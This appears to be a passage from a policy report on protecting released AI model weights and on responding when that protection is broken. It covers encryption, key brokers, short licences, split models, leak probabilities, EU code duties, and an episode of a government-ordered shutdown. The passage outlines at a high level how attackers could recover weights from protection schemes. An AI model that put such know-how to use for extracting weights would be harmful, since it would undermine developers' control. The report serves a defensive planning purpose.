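Offensive evaluation means paying or inviting people to attack the scheme before release. This would have been the most direct way to find the flaw, since the attack took so few resources to run. Yang and colleagues recommend it even for schemes with proofs, because a real system can differ from the one in the proof. A developer could first try a new scheme on an obsolete model and offer a prize for recovering the weights.

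The last principle, compatibility, would have drawn attention to TaylorMLP's unusual layers, which need special software, but it would not have revealed the flaw. Customers can also move to a new scheme more easily with standard formats, because they can keep their existing programs.

None of the four principles requires designers to plan for replacing a broken scheme, so a developer has to add that requirement.

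### Ways to limit the damage, and their costs

A staged release starts with a small group and expands if nothing goes wrong. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, previewing it to partners approved by the US government. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the full weights by 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports they examined, though they caution that developers may not report everything they do.

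Releasing a model in stages delays sales, and a short preview is unlikely to reveal a weakness in the protection. The attack on TaylorMLP, for example, appeared eight months after the scheme did. A preview is more useful if the developer pays people to attack the scheme while few copies exist.

Limiting the number of copies reduces the chance of a leak after a break. If each customer independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking its copy, going from 200 customers to 20 lowers the chance of at least one leak from 87 to 18 percent, but the developer loses 180 customers. The EU code includes a comparable measure for weights that developers have not released. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a requirement to keep a registry of every device and location that holds the weights.

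A developer can also encrypt the model separately for each customer. A leaked key would then open only one customer's file, and the developer could tell whose key it was. Encrypting 200 versions of Qwen3-8B would take about two hours at the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, and storing them would take 3.2 TB. The closest precedent is in the film industry, which gives each licensed disc player its own keys. But separate keys don't help once a customer has extracted the weights, because the weights are the same in every file.

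A model with a short-lived licence stops working unless the developer keeps renewing the licence. Google's connected Gemini servers follow a similar principle. A shorter licence lets the developer react faster to a break but makes customers more vulnerable to ordinary outages. The table assumes that customers renew at the moment of expiry and that expiry times are spread evenly.

| Licence length | Longest a machine runs after the developer refuses renewal | Customers stopped by a six-hour outage |
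|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 100% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 25% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 0.07% |

Renewing early gives a better compromise. If the software renews a seven-day licence every day, a six-hour outage stops nobody, and a refusal still takes effect within a week.

The developer can keep more control by running part of the model on its own server, but this adds a network delay to every token. Casper and colleagues report that most research on splitting models has other aims, such as fitting large models onto small devices. They warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and that researchers don't understand well how the difficulty grows with its size.

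Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, so a developer could release an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt inputs for it. Current software can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Llama-3-8B has 8 billion.

### Three releases after the same break

To compare these choices, imagine that a developer releases a model in one of three ways. Nine months later, researchers publish a working attack on the protection. In each case:

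- Nobody knew of the attack earlier or stole the weights some other way.
- The developer responds on the day of publication.
- Anyone able to recover the weights has an independent 1 percent chance of posting them online.

The first release is a public file that 10,000 people have downloaded. A keyless transformation protects it, and the attack takes minutes on a desktop computer.

The second is an encrypted file for 200 customers, with a key broker and trusted hardware. Of these customers, 160 are running the model and 40 have never requested the key. The key stays in protected memory, and licences last one day. The attack takes a few hours, works only while the model is running, and uses a chip flaw that an update can fix.

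The third example is a model released to 200 customers, with part of its weights kept on the developer's server. The attack reconstructs that part from a million recorded answers. Twelve customers have that many, and customers don't pool their records. The developer immediately limits each of the other 188 to a total of fewer than a million answers, to keep them from using the attack.

| | Keyless file | Encrypted file with a broker | Model partly on a server |
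|---|---|---|---|
| Who can recover the weights | All 10,000 people, and anyone they give the file to | Up to 160 customers, for up to a day | 12 customers |
| Chance that somebody posts them | Almost 100% | Up to 80% | 11% |
| What the developer can change | The download page and future models | Key release, software and accepted hardware | Query limits, accounts and the server's software |
| What users lose | Nothing | Service until they install the update | Heavy use, once they reach the limit |

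Customers' honesty matters less for the keyless file than for the others. If each person had a 0.1 percent chance of posting, the keyless weights would still almost certainly leak, but the chance of a leak would fall to 15 percent for the encrypted file and about 1 percent for the split model.

The chance that the encrypted release leaks depends heavily on how long the attack takes. If a customer needed a week to set up the attack, one-day licences would expire before anyone succeeded. With 30-day licences, about 123 customers would still have at least a week left, and the chance of a leak would be 71 percent.

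The split model's result depends on the invented figure of a million answers. If a thousand were enough, all 200 customers would probably already have that many, and the chance of a leak would rise to 87 percent. Someone who broke into the developer's server could also take the hidden part without any answers.

Users of the encrypted file face the longest interruption. If their servers received updates at the pace of the median manufacturer in Van Schaik and colleagues' study of SGX flaws, about 80 of the 160 active customers would still be waiting for an update after 52 days. No update can fix a flaw like TEE.fail, so all 160 would need other hardware unless the developer trusted them with the vulnerable machines.

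### Writing the response plan

A developer who has to decide all this on the day of the attack will lose time that customers could use to extract the weights. A written plan should therefore specify what triggers each action and who carries it out. For the encrypted release, it might look like this:

| Trigger | First action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher privately reports an attack | Reproduce it within two days and stop deliveries to new customers | Head of security |
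| Somebody publishes a working attack | Stop renewing licences for vulnerable machines and inform customers the same day | Duty officer for the key broker |
| The original weights appear online | Request their removal, notify regulators and reconsider the shutdown | Head of legal affairs |
| A fix becomes available | Test it and restore service to updated machines | Head of operations |

The duty officer needs authority to cut off customers without waiting for a meeting. Customers should agree to this in their contracts, and a hospital that relies on the model needs a substitute ready. The developer should also rehearse the shutdown on a test system, because a broker that has never had to withhold a key may not work correctly in an emergency.

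Once a model's weights are available online, keeping customers cut off does little to protect the weights. If the flaw doesn't also endanger customers' own data, the developer can restore service for that model while keeping later models off the vulnerable machines.

The EU code covers several parts of such a plan. Before release, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on why they consider the model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that would change. A developer could list a break in the protection as one of those conditions. If the protection were then broken, the developer would have to update the report and might have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though the code gives no method for recalling a file from a customer's disk.

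Signatories to the code also assign responsibility for managing risks. The arrangement that the code presumes to be sufficient includes at least one senior executive who monitors risk and has no responsibility for products or research. This could matter after a protection is broken, when the head of product may be reluctant to cut off paying customers.

The code may also give the developer some warning, because it allows a developer to delay publication of independent evaluators' findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. Other researchers are free to publish immediately.

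If the model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include theft of weights, the developer must send an initial report within five days of learning of that involvement. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A published attack on its own might not count as a breach.

The code is less clear about how long the duty to secure the weights lasts. The duty ends when the weights are "made publicly available for download" or securely deleted. A TaylorMLP file doesn't openly contain the original weights, so the duty seems to continue after the file is released. But the wording doesn't specify who has to make the weights public, so a developer might argue that the duty ends if a thief uploads them. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026,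 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Security guidance from RAND, a US research organisation, focuses on preventing theft. The overall guide is *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026). The deployment page of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for weights, each of which restricts access to the weights, encrypts them or keeps them in a secure place. One is to store weights on secure servers rather than local devices, but a developer can't fully do this when it releases a model to run on customers' machines. RAND also includes incident response at every stage of a model's life, so developers could add a plan for broken protection there.

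Templates for company policies are similarly general. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework based on the EU code. It includes deadlines for reporting incidents and encryption of unreleased weights, and its November version has a section on readiness for serious incidents. Developers can also start from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry template for AI incidents of all kinds.

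### Who else can use the off switch

A developer who can stop a customer's copy after a break can also stop it for other reasons, including a government order. For example, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control directive it received on 12 June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

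Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, the company said, it couldn't exclude only foreign nationals at such short notice. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirmed the shutdown that night.

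The government worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US institutions, as the National Law Review reported later that month.

These models ran on servers under Anthropic's control, so the episode doesn't show that a government can disable released weights. But a developer who controls a key broker could receive a similar order and stop renewing customers' licences, whereas a TaylorMLP file would keep working. At the G7 summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States could switch off access overnight.

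Customers could ask for longer licences, a broker in their own country, or an emergency licence held by a third party. Each would protect them from a sudden shutdown, but could also give an attacker more time after the protection is broken. Some customers, such as those running Gemini at fully disconnected sites, can't use online renewal.

The effect on privacy depends on the design. A licence server tracks which machines are running and when, but it doesn't need to receive any prompts. A split model like SLIP is worse for privacy if the developer's server is the trusted party, because that server receives the user's input.

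### More parts, more ways to fail

Every replaceable part also needs maintenance. If a model depends on a key broker, an attestation service and a licence server, each working 99.9 percent of the time and failing independently, at least one of them will be down for a total of about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if the model depended on only one service. The missing key on Apple's server in July 2025 caused this kind of failure without any reported attack.

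Developers may add an offline mode for emergencies, but this creates a new weakness. If the model runs without a licence whenever it can't reach the server, a customer can avoid the licence check by unplugging the network cable. Support for old hardware creates a similar risk, because an attacker can present an old machine with a flaw that the broker would reject in a new one.

Replaceable protection is still possible despite these problems, but they are a reason to keep the system small, with few exceptions. The broker also needs strong protection, because someone who took control of it could release the key to an unprotected computer or cut off every customer at once.

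### Releasing openly, or not at all

For many models, an open release without protection is a better choice than a protected one. The UK AI Security Institute says open weights support research, let more people test models for flaws and make the market less concentrated. The developer gives up control of the copies, but can do so knowingly instead of relying on a protection scheme that may fail.

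Protection is particularly hard to justify if a better model is already freely available. The EU code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one with publicly downloadable weights. A company might still want to protect a less capable model trained on private data, because the data could remain valuable or sensitive.

The UK AI Security Institute considers withholding the weights a strong defence when public access to them would be too dangerous. The developer can offer the model through an API instead. Anthropic was able to shut down Fable 5 within hours and later restore it with new safeguards because customers didn't have the weights. But the developer still has to defend its servers, and a hospital that can't send its records to another company would have to use a less capable open model or none at all.
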